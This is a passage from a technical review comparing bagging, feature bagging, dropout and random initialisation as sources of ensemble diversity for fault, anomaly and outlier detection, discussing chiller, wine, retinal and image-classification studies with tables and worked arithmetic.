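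Laurent and colleagues repeated the comparison with Masksembles networks that were almost the same size as a single network. The results for three network designs, again with CIFAR-10 and house numbers, were less impressive:

| | One network | Masksembles | Four separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18: AUROC | 0.897 | 0.895 | 0.913 |
| ResNet-18: FPR95 | 33.8% | 27.8% | 18.0% |
| ResNet-50: AUROC | 0.919 | 0.922 | 0.947 |
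| ResNet-50: FPR95 | 23.6% | 22.1% | 15.5% |
| Wide ResNet-28-10: AUROC | 0.932 | 0.950 | 0.960 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10: FPR95 | 20.4% | 14.5% | 12.5% |

The false positive rate fell for all three networks. AUROC rose clearly only for the Wide ResNet and hardly changed for the two smaller networks, perhaps because the Wide ResNet has enough units to set some aside for each member. Laurent and colleagues scored every image by its highest averaged class probability, so these gains did not depend on measuring disagreement directly.

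## Which did best when all were tested on the same faults?

In July 2020, Jin and colleagues tested sample bagging, feature bagging and dropout on the same faults. They used decision trees and plain neural networks with two to eight layers, all small by current standards. The bagged ensembles did slightly better than the dropout ensembles, but for trees the choice of threshold made a bigger difference. The experiment can't show whether sample bagging or feature bagging was more useful, because the researchers varied the two together and did not report them separately.

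### A chiller and a set of wines

The main dataset comes from a 90-ton chiller, a machine that cools water for large buildings. (A ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of cooling power.) Engineers introduced faults at four levels of severity, for example by plugging some of the condenser's tubes to imitate fouling. According to Jin's doctoral dissertation, *Incipient Anomaly Detection with Ensemble Learning* (2020), which uses the same data, the chiller ran under 27 combinations of load and water temperature, and the sensors took a reading every ten seconds. The engineers recorded eight faults, but the researchers used only six because an earlier study had found problems with the data on the other two.

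The six faults are reduced water flow in the condenser, reduced water flow in the evaporator, a refrigerant leak, too much refrigerant, a fouled condenser, and non-condensable gas in the refrigerant. Each reading has sixteen features, mostly temperatures and pressures. The features include both water flow rates, so a flow fault changes one of them directly. The other four faults are harder to detect because their readings lie closer to normal ones, and some of the milder examples overlap with normal readings in a two-dimensional plot.

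The classifiers learned only from normal readings and faults of severity 4. One test set contained new examples of the same kinds. The other contained faults of severities 1 to 3 and normal readings collected under different conditions.

The second dataset contains 11 chemical measurements and a quality rating for each of a large number of white Portuguese wines. Jin and colleagues treated the ratings as if they were levels of a fault:

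| | Normal | Severity 1 | Severity 2 | Severity 3 | Severity 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 8 or above | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 or below |

The classifiers again learned only from the two extremes. Nothing is wrong with a wine rated 7, so this was a test of the method rather than a realistic application. It was also a harder test, with only 141 "normal" wines in the training data, and no model separated even the extremes as well as on the chiller data.

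### From thousands of models to the best hundred

The researchers trained three kinds of ensemble, with 1 to 64 members, and tried every combination of a long list of settings:

| | Bagged trees | Bagged networks | Dropout networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features per member | 50–100% | 50–100% | All |
| Training examples per member | 20–100% | 20–100% | All |
| Depth | 8–15 levels (chiller), 4–15 (wine) | 2–8 layers | 2–8 layers |
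| Dropout rate | None | None | 5–25% |
| Passes through the training data | Not applicable | 100 | 200 |
| Models compared | 21,060 | 120,960 | 36,288 |

The last row counts each ensemble once per threshold, so the number of training runs was much smaller. The networks also varied in their training algorithm and in how many examples they processed at a time.

An engineer with no examples of intermediate-severity faults would have to choose among these models using normal data and severe faults alone. Jin and colleagues imitated that situation:

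1. Discard every model whose false positive rate on the training data exceeds a limit, which was 1% for the chiller and 10% for the wines.
2. Of the rest, keep the 100 models that miss the fewest severe faults.
3. Test those 100 on the intermediate-severity faults.

The published results describe these top 100 models for each ensemble size, so they show what a careful engineer could expect, not how a typical ensemble performs. However, the selection has a limited effect because single neural networks already detected almost all the severe chiller faults. Ranking them on those faults therefore does little to predict which will detect mild ones well.

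### Two rules for raising an alarm

On the chiller data, each classifier gives a probability to seven classes, one for normal operation and one for each fault. The usual rule averages the members' probabilities and raises an alarm only if the most likely class is a fault. It can therefore miss a fault even when the combined probability of the faults is above one half. For example, if the averages are 0.40 for normal operation, 0.35 for a refrigerant leak and 0.25 for too much refrigerant, the rule raises no alarm, although the two faults together have a probability of 0.60.

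The constant false alarm rate method instead sets the threshold from normal training data. If 1% of the normal training readings have an average "normal" probability below 0.93, a tolerance of 1% puts the threshold at 0.93. The reading just described would then raise an alarm.

This second rule detected more faults in almost every comparison. The advantage was greatest for large ensembles of trees, where the detection rate on intermediate-severity faults was about 15% higher on the chiller data and about 35% higher on the wine data. The advantage grew quickly as the first members were added and levelled off at around 32 members. For severe faults, small ensembles of trees using this rule reached detection rates that otherwise required larger ones. A single network detected nearly all the severe faults under either rule, so networks had little room to improve.

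Both rules use the same probabilities, so the gain comes entirely from where the threshold lies. Classifiers trained only on normal readings and severe faults separate the two by a wide margin, and most normal readings score far from the point where another class becomes more likely. Moving the threshold into that gap catches many mild faults and causes few extra false alarms.

The method needs enough normal data. With 141 normal wines, a tolerance of 10% means about 14 wines determine the threshold. Larger bagged ensembles raised slightly more false alarms on new normal wines, and Jin and colleagues suspect there were too few training wines to represent normal wines in general.

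Even with the better rule, the selected models detected only about half of the mildest chiller faults. An autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce normal readings and flags readings it reproduces badly, did about as well on these faults without any faults in its training data. But it did far worse on severities 2 to 4. On the wines, models trained only on normal data had detection rates at least 20 percentage points lower than the classifiers at every severity. Training on severe examples evidently helps a classifier detect milder ones.

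### Why larger ensembles missed more mild faults

Under the likeliest-class rule, adding members made detection of the mildest faults worse. Simple arithmetic explains how averaging over more members can increase errors instead of removing them.

Take two classes, so that the rule amounts to a threshold of 0.5. Suppose that for some mild fault, 40% of all possible members give a fault probability of 0.9 and the other 60% give 0.1. In a large ensemble the mean is

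$$0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.42,$$

so the ensemble misses the fault. A single member would have caught it with a probability of 40%. If the members are independent draws, the chance of detection changes with the size of the ensemble as follows:

| Members | Threshold of 0.5 | Threshold of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 32% | 92% |
| 25 | 15% | 99.8% |
| 65 | 5% | Almost 100% |

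With a threshold of 0.5, the ensemble detects the fault only if more than half its members do. The members of a larger ensemble tend to reflect the 40:60 split more closely, so a majority is less likely to detect the fault by chance. With a threshold of 0.2, only one member in five needs to detect it, and in a large ensemble at least that many almost always do.

Averaging therefore makes the result more predictable, which helps or hurts depending on which side of the threshold the long-run mean is on. For a more severe fault that 70% of members recognise, a larger ensemble does better under both thresholds. Real members are not independent, so the decline would be slower than in the table. In the experiments, detection of the mildest faults rose slightly with ensemble size when the threshold came from normal data.

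### Uneven bagged members and nearly identical dropout members

To find the cause of the decline, Jin and colleagues examined the individual members of two 64-member ensembles, one of trees and one of networks. Each member was trained on 14 of the 16 features and 80% of the 20,272 training examples. The members varied widely in how many of the mildest faults they detected, and the poor ones lowered the average. As mentioned earlier, every member with low error rates on the training distribution outperformed the full ensemble.

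Suppose 32 good members give a mild fault a probability of 0.7 and 32 poor ones give it 0.2. The mean is 0.45, so the ensemble misses the fault at a threshold of 0.5, while the good members alone would have flagged it.

Feature bagging may have produced some of the poor members. Each member is trained on 14 of the 16 features, so one in eight lacks the sensor for the condenser's water flow and can detect a flow fault only from temperatures and pressures. But the researchers did not check which features the poor members lacked, and a bad sample of training examples or an unlucky training run could also be responsible.

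Dropout gave the opposite result. In a network with a dropout rate of 0.15, all the passes detected nearly the same number of mild faults, and their average did about as well as any one of them, as expected of members that share all their weights. More passes therefore made little difference to detection, but they raised the accuracy of diagnosis (identifying the particular fault) by 5 to 10 percentage points.

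Overall, dropout ensembles were slightly worse than bagged trees and bagged networks at both detection and diagnosis. Jin and colleagues still recommend them as an alternative that needs less computation. Training 64 networks for 100 passes each takes 6,400 passes through the data (fewer if each network gets only part of the data), compared with 200 for one dropout network.

Jin later played down this advantage. Engineers usually train many networks anyway while looking for good settings, and they can combine those networks into an ensemble with little extra work. Only someone who already knows which settings to use benefits from the saving.

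### Adding the spread to the mean

The July study also introduced a score called MEAN-STD, which combines the members' average with their disagreement. For each class $j$, let $\mu_j$ be the mean of the members' probabilities and $\sigma_j$ their standard deviation. The score is

$$\theta_j = \begin{cases} \mu_j - \lambda\sigma_j & \text{for the normal class,} \\ \mu_j + \lambda\sigma_j & \text{for each fault class,} \end{cases}$$

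where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the disagreement. The researchers used $\lambda = 1$ throughout. The idea is that when members disagree, it is risky to believe that the machine is normal.

In the five-member example at the start of this report, the unfamiliar input had a mean fault probability of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.32. The normal class scores 0.60 − 0.32 = 0.28 and the fault class scores 0.40 + 0.32 = 0.72. A rule that picks the higher score flags the input as a fault, whereas a rule based on the mean alone would have classified it as normal.

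Yet in the experiments MEAN-STD detected hardly more faults than the mean. Jin and colleagues suggest that the mean already reflects most of the disagreement. This is easy to verify when members give probabilities close to 0 or 1. If a share $m$ of them report a fault, the mean fault probability is $m$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{m(1-m)}$. Their sum rises from 0 to 1 as $m$ goes from 0 to 0.5, and stays at 1 or above for larger $m$. Any threshold below 1 on the sum therefore flags the same inputs as some lower threshold on the mean, so the two scores are interchangeable in this case if the threshold comes from normal data.

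The combined score, MEAN-STD, did improve diagnosis, especially with large ensembles of trees. Suppose 60% of the trees give "normal" a probability of 1 and the other 40% give a refrigerant leak a probability of 1. The mean ranks "normal" first. The standard deviation is 0.49 for both classes, and MEAN-STD subtracts it from the mean for "normal" and adds it to the mean for the leak, giving scores of 0.11 and 0.89. With 64 trees, the true fault was among the two highest-scoring classes for almost 60% of the mildest chiller faults. For dropout networks on the chiller data, the choice of score made little difference to diagnosis because predictions varied so little between passes.

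### Why the study cannot rank the sources

The settings included six shares of features and five shares of examples, which makes 30 combinations. Five gave every member all the features, so they used sample bagging alone. Comparing these with the other 25 would have shown what feature bagging added. But the published results are for the best 100 models across all 30 combinations, and they don't show which combinations those models came from.

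The ensemble members also differed for reasons other than bagging. The tree-building algorithm chose among random splits at each step, and the networks presumably started from different random weights. Jin and colleagues did not report separate results for an ensemble of networks all trained on the full data, which would have shown how much bagging added.

The comparison with dropout also has problems. The dropout networks trained for twice as long as the others, which may have helped them, because dropout slows learning, or may have made them overconfident. The bagged networks came from a pool more than three times as large, so their top 100 were a more select group. Since dropout was only slightly worse, either difference could matter. The finding that dropout members hardly differ from one another is more reliable, because the researchers observed it directly and other experiments support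 it.

### Follow-ups on chillers, eyes and power networks

In August 2020, Jin and colleagues tested ensembles of 5 to 25 members on the chiller data again, this time using only sample bagging. They now counted severities 1 and 2 as mild and put severities 3 and 4 in the training data. Ensembles of just five members did much better than a single classifier. Trees continued to improve as the ensembles grew, but networks gained much less, probably because a single network is already a stronger classifier than a single tree.

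Sample bagging barely helped a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the normal data and flags whatever falls outside it. This may be because the machine is what Breiman called a stable learner, so its boundary changes little when some of the normal readings are missing.

The most effective measure was including mild faults in the training data, which is separate from ensemble diversity. Even a small number greatly improved detection of such faults. An engineer who can obtain a few examples should probably add them before adjusting the ensemble.

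The same study tested using the ensemble's uncertainty to find missed faults. After the classifiers raised their alarms, a human expert would check the small share of remaining readings with the most uncertain predictions. Choosing the readings whose mean was closest to the threshold found more missed faults than choosing those with the highest variance, and the researchers supported this result with a theorem.

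They found the same on 88,702 photographs of retinas, which doctors had graded for damage caused by diabetes. But these ensembles got their diversity from more than sample bagging. The researchers trained a pool of networks that differed in design, image resolution, training data, length of training and the random alterations made to the training images. They threw out the bad networks and drew ensemble members at random from the rest.

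Jin used the retinal photographs to compare such ensembles with 50 dropout passes through a single network. A third method also used one network 50 times, but altered the brightness, cropping and other properties of the photograph each time. The table shows which photographs made up the most uncertain 10%, judged by the mean:

| | Healthy | Mild damage | Moderate damage | Severe damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
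| All photographs | 73.6% | 7.0% | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Separate networks | 8.2% | 15.8% | 69.8% | 6.2% |
| Dropout | 44.3% | 7.3% | 37.9% | 10.5% |
| Altered photographs | 30.8% | 15.1% | 43.7% | 10.4% |
| Single network | 66.9% | 8.6% | 17.3% | 7.3% |

Moderate damage is the lowest grade that calls for a referral, so these are the cases a doctor would most want to see. With dropout, the doctor would spend nearly half their time on healthy eyes. The gap was smaller for the most uncertain 1%, where healthy eyes made up 1.4% with separate networks and 10.8% with dropout. All three ensemble methods were also highly uncertain about photographs of unrelated objects, so the choice of method matters mainly for difficult cases. The comparison doesn't isolate bagging, because the separate networks differed in many ways. Many of Jin's networks had also been trained on some moderate cases.

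Both the July study and this follow-up tested milder versions of known faults. In *Generalizing Fault Detection Against Domain Shifts Using Stratification-Aware Cross-Validation*, Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020) tested faults of an entirely new kind. They used data from the chiller, a building's air-handling units and a simulated power network. In each experiment they left one group of faults out of the training data, such as all refrigerant leaks or all faults at one location in the network. The ensembles had 5 or 10 members and used only sample bagging.

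Most of the unseen faults were easy to detect, probably because they resembled faults in the training data. On the chiller, only refrigerant leaks and condenser fouling were very hard to detect. To select their models, Tan and colleagues left out one known type of fault at a time, trained on the others, and preferred settings that still detected the missing type. They missed fewer of the difficult faults this way than with the usual practice of setting aside random examples.

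Averaging the models from these trial runs also worked better than training one final model on all the data. Each of these models was trained without one type of fault, so the procedure resembles sample bagging that removes whole groups of examples instead of random ones. In these tests, variance found more missed faults than the mean did, the reverse of the result for mild faults, and Tan and colleagues could not explain why.

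### Later comparisons

Later researchers have compared some of the sources of diversity separately, though mostly outside engineering and without feature bagging. The most useful comparison for sensor-like data is *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020), which used intensive care records. Its networks used 588 features to predict whether a patient would die in hospital. *Trust Issues* tested three ensembles, one trained on different subsets of the data, one trained on all the data and one using dropout. All three predicted deaths about equally well, with AUROCs between 0.844 and 0.849, so differences in accuracy could not distort the comparison.

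All the methods did about equally badly. Ulmer and colleagues left groups of patients out of the training data, such as everyone with epilepsy or everyone admitted for planned treatment, and checked whether the models were less certain about those patients. The models were noticeably less certain only about newborns, whose records differed most from the rest.

In another test they multiplied one randomly chosen feature by up to 10,000, as a faulty device or a typing error might do. Most models became more certain as the values became more extreme, and their AUROCs fell far below 0.5. This is probably due to the last step of such a network, which converts its output to a probability. If an extreme value pushes the outputs of two members to 20 and 40, both give a probability of practically 1, so they agree almost perfectly even if they were trained on different data and the input is very unfamiliar.

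One type, the anchored ensemble, avoided this problem. Its training pulls each network's weights towards a different random point, which keeps the networks further apart. It was slightly worse at predicting deaths, with AUROCs of 0.837 and 0.832 on the two collections of records, and it did no better than the others at recognising most unfamiliar groups of patients.

*Evaluating deep learning models for fault diagnosis of a rotating machinery* (2024) compared deep ensembles with a dropout network on a standard collection of recordings. The deep ensembles detected unseen faults better at both thresholds tested and made predictions faster. The amount and type of noise in the recordings considerably affected the results, and the study covers only one dataset.

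Results from medical studies are mostly similar. In *Dual-distribution discrepancy with self-supervised refinement for anomaly detection in medical images* (2022), deep ensembles consistently beat dropout at finding abnormal images. *Beyond a Single Signal* (2026) cites a direct comparison of sample bagging and dropout by Nguyen and colleagues, who predicted doses for radiation therapy. Bagging made smaller errors, but the two methods estimated uncertainty about equally well. Their comparison did not test detection.

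The main exception is the brain recordings mentioned earlier, where dropout came first. *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs* found no clear difference there between deep ensembles and a single network's highest class probability.

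## In unsupervised detection, is it better to sample rows or features?

Sample bagging draws rows (examples) from a data table, while feature bagging draws columns (features). For outlier detectors based on nearest neighbours, small samples of rows have given better and steadier results than subsets of features, with much less computation. However, the main experiment behind this conclusion favoured rows in several ways, and feature bagging may still be better when most features are irrelevant.

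### A direct comparison on 67 datasets

In 2013, Zimek and colleagues compared subsampling with feature bagging, using ensembles of 25 members for each. They tested both with the local outlier factor and two related detectors, LDOF and LoOP, all of which compare a point with its surroundings. The subsamples contained 10% to 90% of the rows, and the baseline was the same detector run on all the data.

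The 60 synthetic datasets each had 20 to 40 features and between two and ten clusters of 600 to 1,000 points. Subsampling improved on the single detector, and smaller samples brought larger improvements. The seven real datasets came from classification problems. In most of them, the researchers removed most of one class, such as malignant tumours, and treated the remaining members as outliers. Samples of 10% usually worked best on these datasets too.

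Feature bagging was less reliable. On some real datasets, its AUROC was at or below chance. When the researchers varied the number of neighbours $k$ on one dataset, the results of single detectors and subsampling ensembles rose slowly and steadily, while those of feature bagging fluctuated.

The main exception was the small set of lymphography patients described earlier. A 10% sample of the 148 patients contains only about 15, too few for LDOF. Feature bagging made up for the weakness of LDOF and LoOP on these data.

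Subsampling also required much less computation. With 10% samples, its 25 members need about 2.5 times as many distance calculations as a single detector. Feature bagging needs 25 times as many, although each calculation is somewhat faster because it uses only about three-quarters of the features. In timings on datasets of up to 16,000 points, the subsampling ensemble took about as long as the local outlier factor alone, and feature bagging took several times as long.

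### Why the comparison favoured rows

Zimek and colleagues compared subsampling, which they were proposing, with feature bagging. Their definition of synthetic outliers probably mattered more than any preference for their own method. They stretched and rotated each cluster, then measured each point's Mahalanobis distance from the centre, which uses all the features and accounts for the cluster's shape. They labelled points as outliers if they lay beyond the distance expected to contain 97.5% of the cluster.

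Dropping features discards part of this distance. With 30 features, the cut-off for the squared distance is 47.0. A member with 22 features captures on average 22/30 of a point's squared distance, or 34.5 for a point at the cut-off. The cut-off for 22 features is 36.8, so a typical member would not flag the point. The synthetic data also contained no irrelevant features, so feature bagging had no noise to remove.

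These outliers were rare draws from the clusters themselves, like a 2.10-metre man in a table of heights. They were in-distribution, so the experiment gives little evidence about detecting a fault that disturbs one sensor out of thirty.

The range of $k$, the number of neighbours, may also have favoured subsampling. As derived earlier, the third-nearest neighbour in a 10% sample is about as far away as the 30th-nearest in the full data. Zimek and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 2 to 10 on the synthetic data, so neither the single detector nor feature bagging used a neighbourhood that large.

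Zimek and colleagues recommend subsampling for datasets with many rows and feature bagging for those with very many features. Feature bagging produces ensemble members that are too similar when there are few features, and subsampling leaves too little data when there are few rows.

Other results for feature bagging are also uneven. Pasillas Díaz (2017), in *On the Improvement of Complexity Time and Detection Rate of Outlier Detectors*, compared 50 feature-bagged members with a plain average of four different detectors, one of which was the local outlier factor. These are the AUROCs, with the last two rows averaged over several versions of the dataset:

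| Dataset | Feature bagging, cumulative sum | Feature bagging, breadth-first | Four different detectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.648 | 0.670 | 0.844 |
| Radar signals | 0.865 | 0.882 | 0.871 |
| Lymphography | 0.987 | 0.977 | 0.987 |
| Satellite images | 0.515 | 0.508 | 0.644 |
| Thyroid disease | 0.708 | 0.836 | 0.733 |
| Space shuttle | 0.913 | 0.910 | 0.996 |

The four detectors matched or beat the cumulative sum on every dataset. But the comparison doesn't include the local outlier factor without feature bagging, so it cannot show whether bagging helped or harmed that method. The near-chance result on satellite images may be due to the test. Pasillas Díaz used the smallest class as the outliers, and Zimek and colleagues had already objected that this class closely resembles several others. Lazarevic and Kumar had also got a near-chance result with it.

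### Variable subsampling and rotated bagging

Aggarwal and Sathe proposed improved versions of both methods in 2015. In variable subsampling, each member draws a random number of rows between 50 and 1,000. The second is rotated bagging, described earlier, and a third, variable rotated bagging, combines the two.

Rayana and colleagues tested all three independently on 16 real datasets, with 100 members per ensemble. They also tested an isolation forest, fixed subsamples of 10% and 50%, and their own method, CARE. CARE starts with 100 feature-bagged detectors and gives the more reliable ones more weight. It then removes the most obvious outliers, draws a new sample that favours normal-looking rows, and repeats the process up to 15 times.

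They measured average precision, which summarises precision (the share of flagged points that are outliers) over all thresholds. A detector that scores at random gets an average precision roughly equal to the share of outliers in the data, so 0.10 is about chance if 10% of points are outliers but much better than chance if 1% are.

With the local outlier factor as the base detector, CARE's average precision was only 0.0038 higher than variable subsampling's, averaged over the 16 datasets. It beat rotated bagging and the 50% subsamples on most of them. Variable subsampling came very close to CARE even though CARE also sampled features, weighted its members and could run up to 1,500 detectors instead of 100. This is probably the best evidence that sampling rows alone is a good default.

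The isolation forest did slightly better than CARE on average, by 0.0050, but the two differed widely on some datasets. On a dataset of letters, the forest's average precision was 0.09 and CARE's was 0.50, where random scores would get about 0.06. On recordings of vowels, the forest got 0.13 and CARE got 0.48. The forest did much better than CARE on a dataset of musk molecules, whose outliers form a dense cluster. About 98 of its 3,062 points are outliers, so even a random sample of 1,000 contains about 32 of them, enough to give each outlier five close neighbours.

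Variable subsampling can also make the choice of detector less important. Aggarwal applied it to eight detectors, including nearest-neighbour distances, the local outlier factor and isolation forests. On several datasets the individual members varied widely in quality, but the ensembles built from different detectors performed similarly. The isolation forest was best overall, but Aggarwal warns that comparing it with a single nearest-neighbour detector is unfair because the forest is already an ensemble. Ensembles of detectors that use only the nearest neighbour performed about as well as the forest.

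### Putting scores on a common scale

Averaging the members' scores is meaningful only if the scores are on similar scales. Suppose member A's scores for normal readings have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, while member B's have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Reading P gets 13 from A and 1.0 from B, and reading Q gets 11 and 1.6. The plain average ranks P as more anomalous, with 7.0 against 6.3, even though B's score for Q is six standard deviations above the normal mean and P's highest is only 1.5 above.

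Standardising solves this problem by subtracting each member's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. P's scores become 1.5 and 0, which average 0.75. Q's become 0.5 and 6, which average 3.25, so Q now ranks first.

This matters less for variable subsampling as the number of features grows. With $d$ features, distances to the $k$-th neighbour are about $20^{1/d}$ times as large in a sample of 50 rows as in a sample of 1,000. With two features the factor is 4.5, so members with small samples dominate the average. With 30 features it is only 1.1.

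The local outlier factor mostly avoids this problem, but it can produce extreme values. If several rows are identical, the density around them may be infinite, and some implementations then give nearby points an infinite score, as *Variance Reduction in Outlier Ensembles* mentions. A single infinite score makes the average infinite. When $k$ is small, points that lie very close together by chance have a similar but milder effect.

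Rayana and colleagues convert scores to probabilities between 0 and 1, which limits the influence of any one member. This is a disadvantage for feature bagging when few members have the features that reveal an outlier. If only five of 100 members have them, they can add at most 0.05 to the outlier's average probability, however extreme their original scores were.

A common scale does not make poor members more accurate. CARE therefore estimates each member's error rate from how often pairs of members agree. If members $i$ and $j$ have error rates $e_i$ and $e_j$ and are both wrong with probability $e_{ij}$, they agree with probability

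$$a_{ij} = 1 - e_i - e_j + 2e_{ij}.$$

For example, members that are wrong 10% and 20% of the time, independently of each other, agree on 74% of points. The method infers a plausible set of error rates from the agreement rates of all pairs, then drops members whose estimated rate is 50% or more.

But detectors can also agree because they make the same mistakes. When Rayana and colleagues simulated 11 detectors, the estimates were good if at most two detectors were worse than random guessing, but poor if six were. An engineer without labels can't easily tell which situation applies.

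### When the maximum beats the average

The average works best when most members can detect an outlier faintly, while the maximum works best when a few members can detect it clearly. Suppose an ensemble has 25 members with standardised scores, and each score includes independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC then depends on how the outlier shows up:

| Effect of the outlier on the scores | Average | Maximum |
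|---|---|---|
| Raises all 25 scores by 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Raises one score by 5 | 0.76 | 0.997 |
| Raises one score by 2 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

In the first row, averaging cancels most of the noise, while the maximum picks out the noisiest member. In the second row, the average dilutes one strong signal with 24 uninformative scores. The members of a real ensemble share some of their noise, so averaging helps less.

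Averaging the members' scores suits row sampling, because each member has all the features and can usually detect the same outliers. Taking the maximum may suit feature bagging better if the outliers show up in only a few features.

The thyroid data in Pasillas Díaz's table may be such a case. Breadth-first merging resembles the maximum, because it ranks each point by its best position in any member's list. It reached an AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.708 for the cumulative sum. Pasillas Díaz attributes the gap to a lucky ordering of the members. But the order only rearranges points that have the same best position, and with 50 members, at most 50 points can share one. Each point can therefore move by at most 49 places, which with 3,178 normal points changes the AUROC by at most 49/3,178, or about 0.015. Most of the 0.128 gap must have another cause, probably the merging rule itself.

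On the other five datasets, the two rules differed by less than 0.03. Rayana and colleagues say that researchers usually prefer the average. Aggarwal and Sathe tried combination rules they hoped would be more stable than the average, but these did not improve results significantly and often did worse. The average is a sensible default unless there is reason to expect outliers that only a few members can detect.

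### Sampling rows and features together

Zimek and colleagues suggested combining row and feature sampling as future work. *Random Subspace Learning Approach to High-Dimensional Outliers Detection* (2015) does this by drawing rows with replacement and features without. *Feature Bagging Provides Stability* (2026) explains that features are treated differently because drawing them with replacement could select the same feature more than once.

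Pasillas Díaz and Sylvie Ratté combined row and feature sampling for the local outlier factor. Each member draws its features as in ordinary feature bagging, but looks for neighbours only in a small sample of rows, such as 10%. This method detected outliers better and faster than feature bagging on real data and on synthetic data in which up to 20 of the 40 features were irrelevant. However, they compared it only with the local outlier factor and feature bagging, so it is unclear whether it beats row sampling alone, which could account for much of the gain. Its results also depend on the size of the subsample, according to the survey *Outlier Detection using AI* (2021).

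Sampling rows can also reduce the benefit of sampling features, by removing most of the close neighbours that make small subsets of features useful. In the earlier example with 1,000 readings, about 40 matched a given normal reading on two sensors, but only 1.6 did on four. A 10% sample of the rows reduces these numbers to 4 and 0.16. It therefore makes sense to keep more of the rows when each member uses very few features.

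Aggarwal describes another way to combine row and feature sampling. Each member draws between 50 and 1,000 rows, picks one feature at random and learns to predict it from all the others. Rows where the prediction is far off get high scores. This method can detect when two thermometers disagree, even if each shows a common temperature. It also uses all the other features, some of which ordinary feature bagging would discard.

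The comparisons so far cover few datasets, and most of those come from classification problems. Zimek and colleagues point out that objects from a rare class are not necessarily outliers. Aggarwal adds that such data favour detectors that look for extreme values, because a rare class is often easy to separate from the others when there are many features.

*MacrOData* (2026) introduces much larger benchmarks for outlier detection, with thousands of datasets. *TaskBridge* (2026) uses ODDBench, which has 790 real datasets with meaningful anomalies such as fraud, equipment failures and defects. A fair test on such a collection would use the same detector for row sampling, feature sampling and both together, and adjust $k$ to the sample size. Recent comparisons often have a narrower purpose. *Adversarial Subspace Generation for Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data* (2025), for example, compares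 ways of selecting or transforming features and includes feature bagging as a baseline.

### Ensembles of neural detectors

Autoencoders, which flag inputs they reproduce badly, can also form an ensemble. Separately trained autoencoders already differ in their random starting weights, and removing random connections from each network before training can make them differ more. Chen, Sathe, Aggarwal and Turaga built ensembles this way in 2017. Unlike dropout, this method keeps the same connections missing throughout training and use, and each member learns its own weights. The members can therefore differ more than dropout members do, but each needs its own training run.

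Removing inputs is the neural version of feature bagging, and its effect depends on whether the ensemble member must still reproduce them. If a member neither receives nor reproduces sensor A, it cannot detect a fault that appears only there. If it must reproduce sensor A without receiving it, it has to predict the value from the other sensors, so a wrong reading stands out. An autoencoder that does receive sensor A may just copy the wrong value.

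Members of the same type may still share a weakness that no sampling removes. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, compared three types of detector on distorted handwritten digits and on photographs of products with defects. One was a kernel density estimator, which scores an image by its distances to the training images and gives the nearest ones the most weight. The others were an autoencoder and a deep one-class network, which measures distance from a central point in features that a network has learned. Some of the AUROCs were:

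| Anomaly | Density estimator | Autoencoder | Deep one-class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred digits | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Rescaled digits | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Damaged metal grids | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Faulty zippers | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.92 |

Even when the autoencoder correctly flagged an anomaly, its high score sometimes came from the wrong part of the image. For a bottle with a large contamination, the score came mostly from fine details at the bottle's edge.

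Kauffmann and colleagues trace these failures to the design of each detector. With many pixels, for instance, the distances between images become very similar, and the density estimator's score is then approximately

$$\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2 + \text{constant},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average training image. An anomalous image that happens to be close to this average gets a low score.

Neither kind of sampling can correct this score, because neither changes the ranking of the images. Averaging the score over many random samples of rows adds the same amount to every image's score, since only $\bar{x}$ varies between samples. Averaging it over random subsets of pixels multiplies the distance term by the same factor for every image.

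Combining different types of detector can help because their weaknesses differ. Kauffmann and colleagues report that their combination improved on the individual models. They call it "bagging", although its members differ in method, not in training data. The four detectors that Pasillas Díaz averaged also differed in type. Aggarwal cautions that such a combination protects against the worst failures of any one detector but cannot consistently beat the best one.

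## In deep networks, does bagging or dropout beat random initialisation?

In experiments on image classifiers, neither bagging nor dropout usually beats random initialisation. Networks that start from different random weights learn different functions even when trained on the same data. Bagging can add to these differences only by withholding some of the data from each network, and the lost data tends to hurt more than the added diversity helps. Dropout needs only one training run, but its ensemble members differ less than separately trained networks do.

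### Why random starts make networks differ

Training changes a model's weights step by step to reduce its loss, a measure of error on the training data. In linear regression with enough data, the loss has a single lowest point, and training reaches it from any initial weights. Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues point out in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (2022) that the models in such an ensemble, if trained on the same data, would all be identical.

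A neural network's loss has many low regions, called basins, and the starting weights strongly influence which one training ends in. *How Good is a Single Basin?* (2024) describes deep ensemble members as reliably reaching different basins. But networks with different weights can still compute the same function. For example, swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs.

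Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 from several random initialisations and compared their predictions as well as their weights. They also made variants of each trained network by applying dropout, changing its weights at random, or taking copies saved during training. The variants made predictions similar to those of the network they came from, even when their weights had moved a long way. Networks trained from different initialisations made clearly different predictions.

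Weak networks can look diverse simply because they make many random errors. To allow for this, Fort and colleagues took the share of images on which two networks chose different classes and divided it by the error rate. They also worked out the most diversity one could expect. If two networks with accuracies $a$ and $b$ make independent errors on a problem with $C$ classes, they differ on a fraction

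$$a(1-b) + b(1-a) + (1-a)(1-b)\,\frac{C-2}{C-1}$$

of the images. Two networks with 90% accuracy and ten classes would differ on 18.9% of them. Separately trained networks fell short of this limit, so their errors are correlated. But at a given accuracy they differed more than the variants of a single network, and the gap was wider for harder problems and stronger networks.

The same pattern appeared on OOD images. When the networks classified pictures of house numbers, the divergence between their predictions (a measure closely related to mutual information) was 0.384 for separate training runs and 0.153 for copies saved during one run. For three methods that randomly change a trained network's weights, it ranged from 0.034 to 0.155.

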